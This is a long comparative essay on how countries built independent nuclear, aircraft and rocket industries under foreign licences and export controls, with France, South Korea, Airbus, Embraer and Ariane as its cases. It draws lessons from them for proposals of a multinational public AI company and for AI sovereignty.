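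The first four columns come from Grubler. The costs, which exclude interest, are simple averages of the plant-by-plant figures in Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012).

Framatome ended its dependence on Westinghouse in stages. In the mid-1970s the CEA bought most of Westinghouse's shares in Framatome, and French suppliers replaced American components series by series, aiming eventually to end the licence. The official reason was exports, because the licence had at first required US government approval for sales abroad. Grubler suspects that the CEA also wanted to regain its role as the nation's reactor designer. In 1981 Framatome and Westinghouse replaced the licence with a cooperation agreement, and in 1984 work began on the first N4, which was entirely French.

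It was also the worst of the six series. Two N4 reactors at Chooz took twelve years to reach their first chain reaction and several more to enter commercial service. The digital control system caused long delays, and engineers had put hot and cold pipes too close together, which led to a large leak in 1998. France never exported an N4. According to Grubler, it sold nine reactors to four countries, all of the original 900-megawatt type.

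### How much the costs rose

For a long time almost nobody outside the French state knew what the reactors had cost. Grubler worked from figures the government released in 2000, using EDF's yearly investment to estimate the cost of each generation. The cost per kilowatt of capacity more than tripled in real terms between the first reactors and the last. The 2010 journal version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, called this "negative learning by doing", because each reactor seemed to make the next one more expensive. Running costs stayed flat.

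In 2012 the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, published what each plant had cost to build. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compared these accounts with Grubler's estimates and found the estimates accurate for the early reactors but much too high for the later ones. In the audited accounts, costs rose by an average of under 4% a year, instead of about 9%. The last plant, Civaux, cost about 1.5 times as much per megawatt as the first, Fessenheim, instead of about 3.5 times. The Civaux figure slightly understates the increase, since Chooz, the other N4 plant, cost nearly twice as much as Fessenheim, but costs still rose far less than Grubler had estimated.

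Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also tried to separate the effect of repetition from that of growth in size. In their regression, each reactor that EDF finished raised the cost of the next by about 1.2%, but if the next was the same size and type, this was offset by a reduction of about 1.1%. Repeating a design therefore kept its cost roughly level, while moving to a new one raised it. They had only 29 pairs of reactors to work with, and size, experience and building time all rose together, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The direction is believable because costs in the table rise with almost every new series. Reactors with better safety indicators also cost more, so some of the increase probably paid for safety.

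EDF, the guaranteed buyer, kept ordering reactors on the basis of demand forecasts that proved far too high. In 1973 the commission that planned the programme expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. In the early 1980s EDF's debt was close to twice its yearly turnover.

### South Korea learns from the sellers

The South Korean government set up KEPCO, which was the country's only electricity company from 1961 to 2001, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Korea*. KEPCO bought its first nuclear plant, Kori 1, complete from Westinghouse. Korean firms did little beyond construction on the plant, which opened in 1978. For its next plants, KEPCO managed the projects itself and bought the reactors, turbines and engineering separately, which gave Korean companies more of the work. It bought more reactors from Westinghouse,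 its first CANDU, and two reactors from Framatome, so Korea was already learning from an earlier licensee.

The big step came in 1987, when KEPCO ordered two reactors from Combustion Engineering, a smaller American maker, on condition that the company also hand over its design know-how. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors, so Combustion Engineering had good reason to agree. Korean engineers worked beside its designers in Connecticut, and Korean firms became the main contractors, with the Americans as subcontractors.

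This led to the OPR-1000, a standard reactor of about 1,000 megawatts, of which Korea built twelve. World Nuclear News' *US court dismisses Westinghouse case against Korea* traces its larger successor, the APR1400, to the System 80+, a later Combustion Engineering design. By the 2010s Korean companies could also make the last important items they had been importing, such as the main coolant pumps and the control system. Korean officials called this technological independence.

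In December 2009 a KEPCO-led group won a contract of about $20 billion for four APR1400s at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, beating a French group that offered the EPR, the successor to the N4. Korea hadn't yet finished an APR1400 at home. The first Barakah reactor entered service in 2021, about four years late, and the fourth in 2024. The EPR that EDF began at Flamanville in Normandy in 2007 reached the grid only in December 2024, after its cost had risen from €3.3 billion to more than €13 billion.

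The Korean price may have been too low. KEPCO and its nuclear subsidiary, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), later went to arbitration in London over who should pay about $1.1 billion of extra costs at Barakah. They withdrew the case in June 2026, according to Financial News, a Korean business daily.

### Westinghouse's claim

Combustion Engineering's nuclear business had meanwhile passed to the Swiss-Swedish group ABB and then, in 2000, to Westinghouse. Korea's licensor now belonged to a company that competed with Korea for orders. This caused little trouble at Barakah, because Westinghouse had a share of the work as a subcontractor. But in October 2022, when Westinghouse and Korea were both pursuing reactor projects in central Europe, Westinghouse sued in Washington. It argued that the APR1400 contained technology it had licensed to Korea, and that Korea needed its permission to export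 the design.

KHNP answered that its licence already let it export the technology without permission or royalties, according to KED Global, a Korean business news service. Steptoe (2025), the law firm that acted for the Korean side, traces the dispute to a 1997 licensing agreement. In September 2023 the court dismissed Westinghouse's suit because only the US Attorney General can enforce the law the company had relied on, so the judge did not have to decide whose technology the APR1400 contained. Arbitrators were due to rule in late 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse reaches agreement on IP with Korean companies*, but the two sides settled in January 2025.

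Korea was in a hurry to settle because KHNP was the preferred bidder for two reactors at Dukovany in the Czech Republic and could have lost the order if the dispute over the technology had stayed open. The settlement is confidential, but its main terms leaked that August. The Asia Business Daily's *Provision of Work and Services to Westinghouse for 50 Years* reported that for every reactor Korea exports, it must pay Westinghouse a $175 million fee and buy $650 million of goods and services from it. The deal lasts 50 years. Blue Roof Politics' *Secret Deal Takes the Shine Off South Korea's Nuclear Export*, a commentary on Korean politics, adds that the deal can be renewed indefinitely and bars KHNP from North America and all of Europe except the Czech Republic.

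KHNP signed the Czech contract in June 2025 for about $18 billion (Jo, 2025). On those figures, Westinghouse would get about 9% of the price of each reactor, four-fifths of it as orders for work it would have to do. Korean industry can probably absorb that, but losing the markets is worse, because several European countries want new reactors and the limit could last until 2075 or beyond. KHNP dropped out of competitions in Sweden, Slovenia and the Netherlands around the time of the settlement, which is consistent with the reported terms.

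### The exception in America

The most important change since then is a plan to build the APR1400 in the United States. In October 2026 the US Department of Commerce outlined a $120 billion framework, financed by South Korea, for eight large reactors, of which six would be Westinghouse AP1000s and two would be APR1400s. In August, *South Korea, US clash over reactor choice in US$350B nuclear deal* (Chen, 2026) had reported that the two governments disagreed over whose design to build and who would run the projects.

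Cameco, the Canadian uranium company that owns 49% of Westinghouse, said the plan needs a one-time waiver of the 2025 settlement, which all but confirms that the settlement restricts Korean sales in North America. In return, Westinghouse would receive about $2 billion of value for each APR1400, according to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026). That sum includes licence fees, engineering, subcontracts and long-term fuel supply, and is more than twice the reported cost of an ordinary export. KHNP and KEPCO agreed to the settlement under the previous, conservative government. When its terms leaked in August 2025, lawmakers of the governing Democratic Party called it a "slave contract". In October 2026 the conservatives accused the government of selling out the country with the new deal, the Korean daily Segye Ilbo reported.

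A Korean group would also get an option to buy 5 to 10% of Westinghouse at a 10% discount if the company goes public (Jo, 2026). The stake seems unlikely to loosen the licence's restrictions. Toshiba bought Westinghouse in 2006 for about $5.4 billion, but even Toshiba never got access to sensitive technology such as reactor design, according to Lee Jeong-yoon, who heads a Korean nuclear safety group (Ko, 2026). Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 and badly damaged Toshiba's finances. Brookfield, a Toronto investment firm, and Cameco own it today, so some of what Korea pays for American technology ends up in Canada, while Washington still controls where the technology can go.

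Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Korean government is negotiating to fund Westinghouse nuclear plants in the U.S* (2026) describes the framework as non-binding, and the governments have not named the sites. On the Czech project, KHNP broke off talks with its Korean builders, Daewoo and Doosan, in late October because it wanted a lump-sum price and they wanted payment for the quantities that the detailed design would require. KHNP hopes to choose a new contractor by July 2027, according to Lee's *KHNP, consortium fail to agree on Czech nuclear plant contract* (2026).

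### How the skill moved and the claim stayed

In both countries a single state-owned utility ordered many similar plants and could promise more. Suppliers could therefore invest in factories before they had the orders, and engineers went from one site to the next while they still remembered the last. The prospect of more orders also gave the buyer bargaining power over the licensor. For example, Combustion Engineering taught Korea to design reactors because it needed Korea's order.

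Engineers keep the skills they gain from building a reactor under licence, but the licensor also keeps its legal claim on the design, which can pass to a new owner with different interests. Korea replaced every imported part, but this did not help because the dispute was about where the design came from. France freed itself from a similar claim, probably because it dealt with the licence early. It bought out most of Westinghouse's stake and negotiated an end to the licence while it was one of the world's biggest reactor customers. Korea was in a much weaker position because it tried to settle the dispute when it already had a foreign customer waiting.

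The closed circle of utility, builder and ministry also weakened safety oversight. Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which French regulators acted independently of the institutions running the programme. France set up an independent nuclear safety authority only in 2006, after finishing all 58 reactors. In Korea, investigators found in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts, including faulty cables that delayed the country's first APR1400. Repetition did help safety in one way, as Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that later reactors of a given type lost less output to faults and had fewer emergency shutdowns than earlier ones.

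### Would any design have done?

The licence may hardly have mattered, and France and Korea might have done as well with any sound reactor that one determined buyer ordered repeatedly. Canada's record supports this. Ontario Hydro repeated a home-grown design, and for many years its reactors ran better than the French ones. The American record supports it too. The United States had the original light-water designs and built about a hundred reactors, more than any other country, but many different utilities ordered customised plants, and by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's figures the last plant cost seven times as much per megawatt as the first.

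Britain is a useful comparison because it kept building gas-graphite reactors after France stopped. It had state-owned utilities and built 40 of these reactors, so it had both scale and a guaranteed buyer. But rival groups of companies designed the stations differently, and Dungeness B, ordered in 1965, produced no electricity until 1983. Britain then bought a Westinghouse design for its next station. Gas-graphite reactors may have been worse, but Britain's failure doesn't prove it, because nobody ever built a long series of identical ones.

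For a country that mainly wants electricity at home, the sceptics are probably right that repetition matters more than the origin of the design. The licence still saved a lot of time. France started from plants that already worked in America and connected about 50 gigawatts to the grid in the 1980s. Canada needed 27 years to get from its wartime decision to Pickering. Licensees also shared the faults of a common design with many other owners, whereas Canada had to work out by itself why its pressure tubes cracked. Korea's customers bought a familiar kind of reactor and could get its fuel from several suppliers.

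The choice of design mattered most for exports. Canada could sell CANDU reactors without anyone's permission but found few buyers. Korea found buyers, but it now has to pay Westinghouse for each sale and ask the company for a waiver to build in the world's largest nuclear market.

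## Airbus and Embraer

Airbus, the European aircraft maker, and Embraer, a smaller one in Brazil, have always bought their engines from other companies, usually American ones. But they own their designs and owe no rival a fee on each sale, unlike Korea, which can build a whole reactor at home but has to pay Westinghouse when it sells one abroad.

Airbus and Embraer both began by using proven engineering to build aircraft of a size that the leading companies had neglected. Airbus took a different technical path only later, with the electronic flight controls of the A320.

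### A wide-body with two engines

In the 1960s the American companies Boeing and Douglas sold most of the jet airliners outside the Soviet bloc. Several European countries had good engineers, but each built its own aircraft in small numbers. In September 1967 the French, West German and British governments agreed to jointly develop an airliner with about 300 seats for short, busy routes.

American companies were about to launch two wide-bodies, the DC-10 and the Lockheed TriStar, that could cross the United States. Both had three engines, which the industry considered the minimum for a wide-body, according to Airbus (2018). The Europeans chose two. Engines are expensive to buy, fuel and maintain, so a twin costs less per flight. However, an American rule kept twins within an hour's flying time of an airport in case one engine failed. That ruled out most ocean crossings but hardly affected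 short routes such as Paris to Frankfurt.

Air France and Lufthansa, the likely first customers, thought 300 seats were too many. The designers cut the aircraft to about 225 seats and raised the cabin floor slightly so that two standard cargo containers would fit side by side underneath (Airbus, 2022). The smaller aircraft, the A300, no longer needed the new engine that Rolls-Royce had planned for it. Airbus could use one that General Electric was developing for the DC-10, which saved the governments the cost of a new engine.

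Political support was weak. Britain left the project in 1969, doubting that the aircraft would sell, though the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on to make the wings. The French were busy with Concorde. Even Lufthansa was reluctant to buy the Airbus. Aviation Week's *The Airbus A300 Legacy, 50 Years After First Flight* quotes its chief, Herbert Culmann, promising to resign if anyone forced him to.

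France and West Germany went ahead, and Airbus Industrie was founded on 18 December 1970. The partnership sold the aircraft, and the national companies that owned it built them. France built the cockpit and did the final assembly, West Germany built most of the fuselage, and Britain built the wings. Spain joined in 1971 and built part of the tail. Britain returned as a full partner in 1979 with a 20% share.

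### The wait for an American order

The A300 first flew in October 1972. A six-week tour of North America in 1973 brought interest but no orders. The aircraft entered service with Air France on 23 May 1974, a few months after oil prices had quadrupled. Airlines stopped buying aircraft, even economical ones. For more than a year in 1976 and 1977 Airbus sold no aircraft, and finished A300s stood in Toulouse without buyers.

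Frank Borman, the former astronaut who ran Eastern Airlines, had seen the aircraft on the tour. In 1977 Eastern took four A300s for a trial, on terms that cost it very little. The planes used 30% less fuel than its TriStars, according to the magazine Airways, and on 6 April 1978 Eastern ordered 23 for $778 million. Pan Am followed the same year. Eastern's order came more than seven years after Airbus was founded, and a private company would probably have run out of money by then.

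### The loans and the WTO

The partner governments financed much of the development through launch aid. A government lent money for a new model, and Airbus repaid it with a levy on each aircraft it delivered. If the model sold badly, the government might never get all its money back. The governments therefore carried much of the risk, at interest rates no bank would have offered.

The United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about subsidies to Airbus in 2004, and on 18 May 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body largely upheld the complaint. USTR, the American government's trade office, counted about $15 billion of confirmed launch aid, covering every model Airbus had made. *Statement by the United States at the June 1, 2011 DSB Meeting* also lists $1.6 billion of share purchases by France and Germany that no commercial investor would have made, and more than $1.2 billion of infrastructure.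 Hamburg, for example, spent about €750 million draining a wetland beside the Airbus factory, then leased the land to Airbus for too little rent.

These summaries come from the winning side, and they omit that the Appellate Body overturned a finding that some of the loans were prohibited export subsidies. But it did accept that launch aid had let Airbus bring out its models when and as it did, which is hard to dispute after the record of the 1970s. The EU won a parallel case over American payments to Boeing. The WTO authorised the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European trade a year in 2019, and the EU to do the same on about $4 billion of American trade in 2020. The rulings came too late to undo the aircraft development that the loans had funded, and the two sides suspended the tariffs in 2021.

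### The A320 and parity with Boeing

In older airliners, cables and hydraulic lines connect the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. In the A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot moves a small stick that sends an electrical signal to computers, which calculate how far to move each surface. The computers also block commands that would stall the aircraft or overload its structure. The A320 was the first airliner with digital controls of this kind. In June 1988, an A320 crashed at an air show in Habsheim, France, killing three people. Investigators blamed the crew, but some pilots distrusted the computers for years.

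The computers saved weight, but their main benefit was probably commercial. Airbus could make much larger aircraft handle like an A320 and give them nearly the same cockpit, so pilots needed only a short course to change from one to another. This gave airlines that owned one Airbus model a reason to buy another. Boeing had nothing equivalent until the 777 in 1995. Airbus introduced the computers eighteen years after its founding, when it already had engineers, customers and a safety record. Lee and Lim saw the same order in Korea, where firms usually followed an existing path before creating a new one.

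Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, by 305 to 281. That was 33 years after its founding and 36 after the three governments' agreement. It now has a clear lead, with 74 aircraft delivered in October 2026 (Orient Aviation, *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October*, 2026) to Boeing's 46 (CAPA, *Boeing reports 165 commercial aircraft orders and 46 deliveries for Oct-2026*, 2026).

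### Embraer's small aircraft

Brazil trained engineers for two decades before it had an aircraft company. The air force set up an engineering school modelled on MIT and, beside it, a research centre, CTA. *Learning, Technical Progress and Competitiveness in the Commuter Aircraft Industry* (Frischtak, 1992), a World Bank paper, reports that the school had trained more than 3,000 engineers by 1988.

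In 1965 the air force needed to replace the old DC-3s that served small towns in the interior. Manufacturers were building ever larger jets, which could not land on short dirt runways, and light aircraft were too small. The air force asked CTA to design something in between. In 1968 a team under the French designer Max Holste flew a prototype of the Bandeirante, a propeller aircraft whose main version carried 19 passengers. The following year the government founded Embraer as a state company to build it, moved the 150 people who had designed it into the company, and ordered 80.

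The team had built one aircraft and did not know how to build eighty. Embraer learned by making a military jet under licence from the Italian company Aermacchi, whose engineers worked beside the Brazilians and taught them how to run an assembly line and control quality. Embraer also built light aircraft designed by the American company Piper, which agreed to charge no royalties because Brazil had made clear that it would shut out every other foreign maker. Embraer therefore did a good deal of licensed copying to learn production, but its own designs stayed free of the licensors' claims.

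Embraer was also lucky in its timing. In 1978 the United States deregulated its airlines, the big carriers dropped small towns, and the commuter airlines that replaced them needed small aircraft. American regulators certified the Bandeirante that same year. Between 1979 and 1982 it took 31.6% of the American market for aircraft with 15 to 19 seats, although it burned over a quarter more fuel than its competitors. It was rugged and cheap, and Brazil lent buyers the money at 9% while customers of American manufacturers paid 15 to 18%. Fairchild, a competitor, asked for import duties and lost. A 30-seat successor, the Brasilia, did even better.

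### Bankruptcy and the regional jets

In the late 1980s Embraer put engineering ambition ahead of what its customers would pay for. With Argentina it developed the CBA-123, a 19-seater with propellers at the back and the most advanced electronics in its class. The plane cost over $5.5 million, but commuter airlines were unwilling to pay much more than $200,000 a seat, or about $3.8 million in total. Airlines had paid for 156 options but turned none of them into firm orders. Then the market slumped after the Gulf War. Embraer was bankrupt by 1994 and lost $337 million that year, according to *Empresa Brasileira de Aeronáutica S.A. (Embraer)*, a company history.

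The government took over much of the debt and sold the company in December 1994 to a group of Brazilian investors. It kept a "golden share", which lets it veto a change of control. The new owners dropped the CBA-123 and cut more than half the jobs, but they finished a 50-seat jet, the ERJ-145, with foreign partners who made major sections and shared the cost. In 1992, Frischtak had considered the jet a prestige project and thought a faster propeller aircraft would be wiser. He was right about the finances, but he underestimated demand for the jet. After it entered service in 1997, Embraer sold about 900 airliners of the family, mostly to carriers feeding the big American airlines. A larger family, the E-Jets, followed in 2004.

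Canada's Bombardier was Embraer's main competitor, and Brazil and Canada each won WTO rulings against the other's subsidies. Bombardier then tried a bigger aircraft, the C Series, which was close in size to the smallest Airbus and Boeing models. It was very good, but developing it nearly bankrupted the company. In 2018 Airbus took a majority share of the programme without paying for it, and Boeing responded by agreeing to pay $4.2 billion for 80% of Embraer's commercial business.

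The Brazilian government did not use its veto. Embraer spent more than a year splitting the business off, but Boeing cancelled the deal in April 2020. Boeing claimed that Embraer had not met the conditions. Embraer said Boeing was inventing excuses because it was short of money after the grounding of the 737 MAX and the start of the pandemic. The dispute ended in arbitration in 2024, with Boeing paying Embraer $150 million.

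The failure seems to have done Embraer no lasting harm. Its order backlog reached a record $35.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Martinez, 2026, *Embraer Order Backlog Hits Record US$35.7B*), and it delivered 175 aircraft in the first nine months of the year (Cardoso, 2026, *Embraer registra recorde de entregas no terceiro trimestre*).

That does not prove the public money was well spent. Frischtak estimated that most makers of commuter aircraft had cost their governments $1–2 billion. He calculated that $1 billion invested at 7% would pay to train 350 more scientists and engineers every year, indefinitely. He also doubted that the specialists at a smaller economy's only aircraft maker would find other work that used their skills well.

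### Controlling a design without making its parts

| | Airbus | Embraer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall design and integration | Own | Own |
| Main structure | Partner companies in Europe | Own at first, later shared with foreign partners |
| Engines | General Electric, Pratt & Whitney, Rolls-Royce and joint ventures between engine makers | Pratt & Whitney, General Electric, Rolls-Royce |
| Cockpit electronics | European and American suppliers | Mostly American suppliers |
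| Proof of safety to regulators | Own responsibility | Own responsibility |
| Sales and support | Own | Own |

Integration means making thousands of parts from different companies work as one aircraft. A regulator must then certify that this combination is safe, and the company that holds the certificate is the one that can change the design. Engine makers compete to get onto the aircraft, and airlines come back to the integrator for repairs and for the next model. According to Frischtak, Embraer never tried to make engines or avionics, both because they were difficult and because it wanted to sell its aircraft widely.

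This gave both companies a great deal of commercial power, but the US government could still restrict their technology and exports. In 1972 it blocked General Electric from sharing the core of a bomber engine with the French company Snecma. It relented in 1973, after Presidents Nixon and Pompidou discussed the matter, on condition that the core stayed under American control. The resulting engine, the CFM56, later powered much of the A320 fleet. In 2006 Washington stopped Embraer from selling military aircraft to Venezuela because they contained American parts. Iran ordered 100 aircraft from Airbus in 2016 and had received three when the United States withdrew the export licences in 2018. The sale needed those licences because American content made up more than a tenth of each aircraft's value.

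The same is likely to apply in AI. A country could own an excellent model and control what it does and who may use it, while American chip rules still limit where the model can run.

### "Airbus for AI"

Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, propose that Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and others merge their efforts into one "Public AI Company". The members would train models together and sell them as one product. A company in each country would adapt the models to its language and run them in local data centres. A later plan for a $500 billion frontier project borrows Airbus's ownership model. Tan and colleagues would start much smaller, with two to four laboratories. They think ten people could build a first product on existing open models in three months, with about $150,000 of computing.

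Tan and colleagues argue that the middle powers together have the talent and money to compete, but that their companies and laboratories compete with one another for funding and prestige. Airbus shows that governments can overcome this, though Britain left before the first aircraft was built. Airbus kept governments paying partly by giving each a fixed share of the work. Tan and colleagues reject permanent national quotas to reduce the risk of politics capturing their proposed company. That is sensible, but it removes one of the main reasons for a parliament to fund the project. Work on a model is also harder to divide than work on an aircraft. One country can make wings for decades, but a single team has to run the main stage of a model's training, so the other members would depend on the country that hosts it.

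It is less clear that the combined resources would be enough. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%, which leaves about 10% for all countries other than the United States and China. They think pooled capacity could probably produce frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up would take much more investment. They are more optimistic about talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

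Airbus also needed a gap in the market, and it found one in the twin-engined wide-body, which nobody had tried to sell before. The proposal is weakest on this point. Tan and colleagues say the proposed company should choose a product that sets it apart from the leaders, but they name frontier models and the interface for using them, which OpenAI already sells. They see an opening because most private companies are giving up on training large models from scratch, but those companies are stopping because they can't do it profitably. According to the proposal's own figures, ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while the chatbot of Mistral, France's leading AI company, had less than 4% even in France.

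Abecassis and colleagues suggest that a better gap is AI reliable enough for industries where failures are unacceptable. Judging by the events of June 2026, another may be AI that foreign customers are less likely to lose access to. An American company cannot promise a foreign hospital or power grid that Washington will never cut it off, but a consortium of middle powers could come closer to making that promise.

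Governments would have to help find customers. In the 1970s there were few airlines and states owned many of them, yet Lufthansa refused to follow politicians' instructions, and Airbus's breakthrough came from an American airline with no obligation to it. AI has hundreds of millions of users, which Tan and colleagues concede makes demand harder to organise, so governments would mostly have to support supply, though public services could commit to buying. The WTO's subsidy rules cover goods, so they would probably not apply to an online AI service, but Washington could retaliate in other ways.

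The comparison works best for sovereignty. Tan and colleagues liken the national companies to flag carriers, which own and operate the aircraft they buy. An airline that owns its aircraft can keep flying them for some time after a quarrel with the manufacturer, and a country that holds a model's parameters can likewise keep running it. Chips take the place of engines in this comparison, but there are fewer suppliers to choose from, whereas Airbus could make three large engine makers, one of them European, compete for its business.

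### Decades against months

Tan and colleagues note that new aircraft take decades, while AI companies release new models every quarter. This difference weakens their analogy more than any other. Airbus had built 561 A300s when production ended in 2007. In October 2026, 38 years after the first A320 entered service, two leasing companies each ordered 75 aircraft from the current A320 family. Launch aid could work because a design that sells for that long can repay its development costs slowly. A government could wait ten years for the levies because the aircraft would still be on sale.

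An AI model that sold as slowly as the A300 did at first would be obsolete long before its first large order. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, went through three versions in 2026.

Once Airbus had entered the market, certification also protected it by limiting competition, because a new aircraft maker must spend years proving to regulators that its design is safe. Eastern knew from the certificate that the A300 met the same standard as an American aircraft. An airline that has trained its pilots and bought spare parts is also reluctant to change suppliers. By contrast, a business can often switch AI models in a few days, and a new AI developer has no regulator's certificate to show customers.

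The fast pace of AI does give latecomers more chances to catch up. A manufacturer that misses a generation of aircraft may wait fifteen years for the next, while an AI laboratory gets another chance within months. The laboratory can also start from open-weight models, which had no equivalent for aircraft makers in 1970. But each new attempt costs money, and the older models will not have earned enough to pay for it. The governments would have to fund a laboratory, its people and its computers for many years without expecting any one model to pay them back. Tan and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that public AI utilities recover the cost of a model in two or three years, though even that may be too long.

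## Independent launch rockets in Europe and Japan

A country that can build a satellite but not a rocket has to ask another country for a launch, and that country can set conditions on what the satellite does. Around 1970 both Western Europe and Japan depended on the United States in this way. Europe responded by building its own rocket, Ariane. In Japan, a university team designed small rockets while a government agency made American rockets under licence.

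### The terms for Symphonie

Most communications satellites at the time used geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and appears to stand still. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat to run a single worldwide system of communications satellites. An American company, Comsat, managed it and at first held 61% of the votes. By 1971 Americans had supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital and received 92% of its spending.

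France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build two communications satellites of their own, called Symphonie. They split the cost and the contracts equally, and repeatedly reassigning work to preserve that balance caused delays. The CIA's declassified memorandum *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) put the cost at almost $130 million, up from $40 million three years earlier.

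In October 1968 NASA, the American space agency, offered to launch Symphonie for a fee if the satellites were experimental. American officials feared that a commercial Symphonie would take traffic from Intelsat, and they had some reason to suspect that the project was commercial. According to the CIA, the two governments had called it experimental to qualify for American technical help, then indicated within months that they saw it as the first phase of a working system.

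The Americans also changed their terms for later European satellites. In October 1970 the State Department wrote that the United States would launch them unless Intelsat objected, which the Europeans took to mean a two-thirds vote against. Johnson's *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs* records that Comsat's president complained in December. In February 1971 the department told the Europeans that a two-thirds vote in favour would be needed. The White House's *Launch Assurance Policy* (1972) then promised all countries launches for peaceful satellites, but only if the project was consistent with international arrangements such as Intelsat's.

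France and West Germany had planned to launch their Symphonie satellites on Europa, a rocket with a British first stage, a French second and a German third. Europa failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. NASA sent a launch contract that June. *Le programme Symphonie* (2014), a history from the French space agency CNES, reports that Article XVI of the contract required the French government to treat the satellite as experimental and not to use it for certain services, notably commercial ones. The Germans were willing to sign and renegotiate later, but the French refused. Diplomatic letters outside the contract eventually settled the matter. In them, France and West Germany confirmed that Symphonie was experimental and agreed to follow Intelsat's decisions if that changed. American rockets launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975.

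American AI companies impose a similar condition today. Their terms of service generally forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model.

### Ariane and the commercial market

France proposed a replacement for Europa in December 1972, six months before it saw Article XVI. It offered to lead the project and carry the risk if its partners paid 40% of the cost, according to SpaceWar. Ministers from ten countries approved the rocket on 31 July 1973. ArianeGroup, the manufacturer, says in *The genesis of Ariane 1* that the impetus was the American refusal to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause".

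The American launch terms were only part of the reason Europe approved Ariane, because other governments wanted things too. In the same deal, West Germany got a space laboratory to fly on the American Space Shuttle, and Britain got a maritime communications satellite. But the American terms gave the French a strong argument at the right moment. André Lebeau, who later headed CNES, thought Ariane would never have won approval if the Americans had sold the two launches without special conditions.

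Ariane followed an established technical path. Its designers deliberately avoided breakthroughs, used liquid fuel as the main American rockets did, and drew on Diamant, the small rocket that launched France's first satellite in 1965. Ariane differed from its competitors in the market it served. American rockets flew mainly for the military and NASA, while Ariane's designers wanted to put communications satellites into geostationary orbit, for which France had a suitable launch site near the equator at Kourou in French Guiana.

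Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979. Europe's governments had too few satellites to keep it busy, so it needed other customers. The man who proposed a company to sell the launches recalls in Via Satellite that many officials in 1978 thought only states could bear the risk. A first order from Intelsat made his proposal more credible, and Arianespace began operating in 1980.

Arianespace also benefited from an American mistake. The United States had planned to stop making single-use rockets and launch everything on the reusable Space Shuttle, but the Shuttle cost far more to fly than its designers had promised. After the *Challenger* accident in January 1986, President Reagan took commercial satellites off the Shuttle. American companies had to restart production of the older rockets, while Arianespace was already selling launches on its own rocket.

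The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Arianespace and the Ariane Family of Rockets* reports that Arianespace sold more than half of the rockets for commercial satellites throughout the 1990s and into the early 2000s. Its Ariane 4 failed on only three of its 116 flights between 1988 and 2003. Governments had paid to develop the rockets, much as they had for Airbus, but sales kept later subsidies "relatively modest", according to Space Intel Report. Even after the first Ariane 5 exploded in 1996, The Independent's *Don't worry about one flop on the launch pad* reported an estimate that Arianespace would win $25–40 billion worth of launches by 2010.

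### How SpaceX undercut it

SpaceX, an American company founded in 2002, advertised Falcon 9 launches for about $60 million. An Ariane 5 launch cost around €150 million or more, usually shared between two satellites. In December 2013 a Falcon 9 carried its first satellite to the high orbit that Ariane had specialised in. The customer was SES, a Luxembourg company that had long launched its satellites with Arianespace.

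SpaceX had a price advantage even before it reused rockets, because it made most of its parts itself and NASA had helped pay for development. It did not land a first stage, the largest and most expensive part, until December 2015, and it first reflew one in March 2017, with SES again the customer.

Reuse then changed the number of launches more than the price. By 2024 SpaceX's list price had risen to about $70 million, but its Falcon rockets flew 134 times that year, mostly with satellites for Starlink, the company's own internet service. Ariane 6, the successor to Ariane 5, flew once. Ariane's main market had also shrunk, from about twenty orders a year for large geostationary satellites to fewer than ten by 2017.

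European governments approved Ariane 6, a rocket designed to fly once, in December 2014, a year before SpaceX's first landing. Alain Charmeau, then head of ArianeGroup, defended this design to *Der Spiegel* in 2018. He argued that with ten launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, his factories would build one rocket a year and then have nothing to do. His arithmetic was right, but it meant Europe needed many more launches before reuse made sense, and SpaceX was taking the customers who might have provided them.

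### Galileo on an American rocket

Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system, built so that Europe would not have to rely on the American GPS. In 2024 two Falcon 9 rockets launched four Galileo satellites, one in April and one in September, because Europe had no suitable rocket of its own available. Ariane 5 had made its last flight in July 2023. Ariane 6, due in 2020, was four years late. Russian Soyuz rockets, which had launched more than half of the earlier Galileo satellites, stopped flying from Kourou after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

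The European Commission budgeted about €180 million for the two launches and needed an agreement with Washington to protect the satellites' secrets on American soil. Europe turned to American launches because it had retired one rocket before the next was ready, and its backup belonged to a government that had become hostile. SpaceX's low prices were not a direct cause.

### Ariane 6 in 2026

Ariane 6 first flew on 9 July 2024. Its tenth flight, on 24 November 2026, carried 36 satellites for Amazon's internet service, and an eleventh should follow on 17 December (Parsonson, *Arianespace Completes 10th Ariane 6 Flight With Next Expected on 17 December*, 2026). That would make six launches this year, the limit after engineers found a turbopump fault (SatNews, *Ariane 6 Turbopump Anomaly Delays Launch Cadence*, 2026).

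The European Space Agency's *Liftoff as Ariane 6 takes flight for the first time* (2026) describes the rocket as cheaper than its predecessors. The original target prices were about €75 million for the smaller version and €115 million for the larger. But in 2023 the agency's members agreed to support it with up to €340 million a year, which suggests that customer payments do not yet cover its costs.

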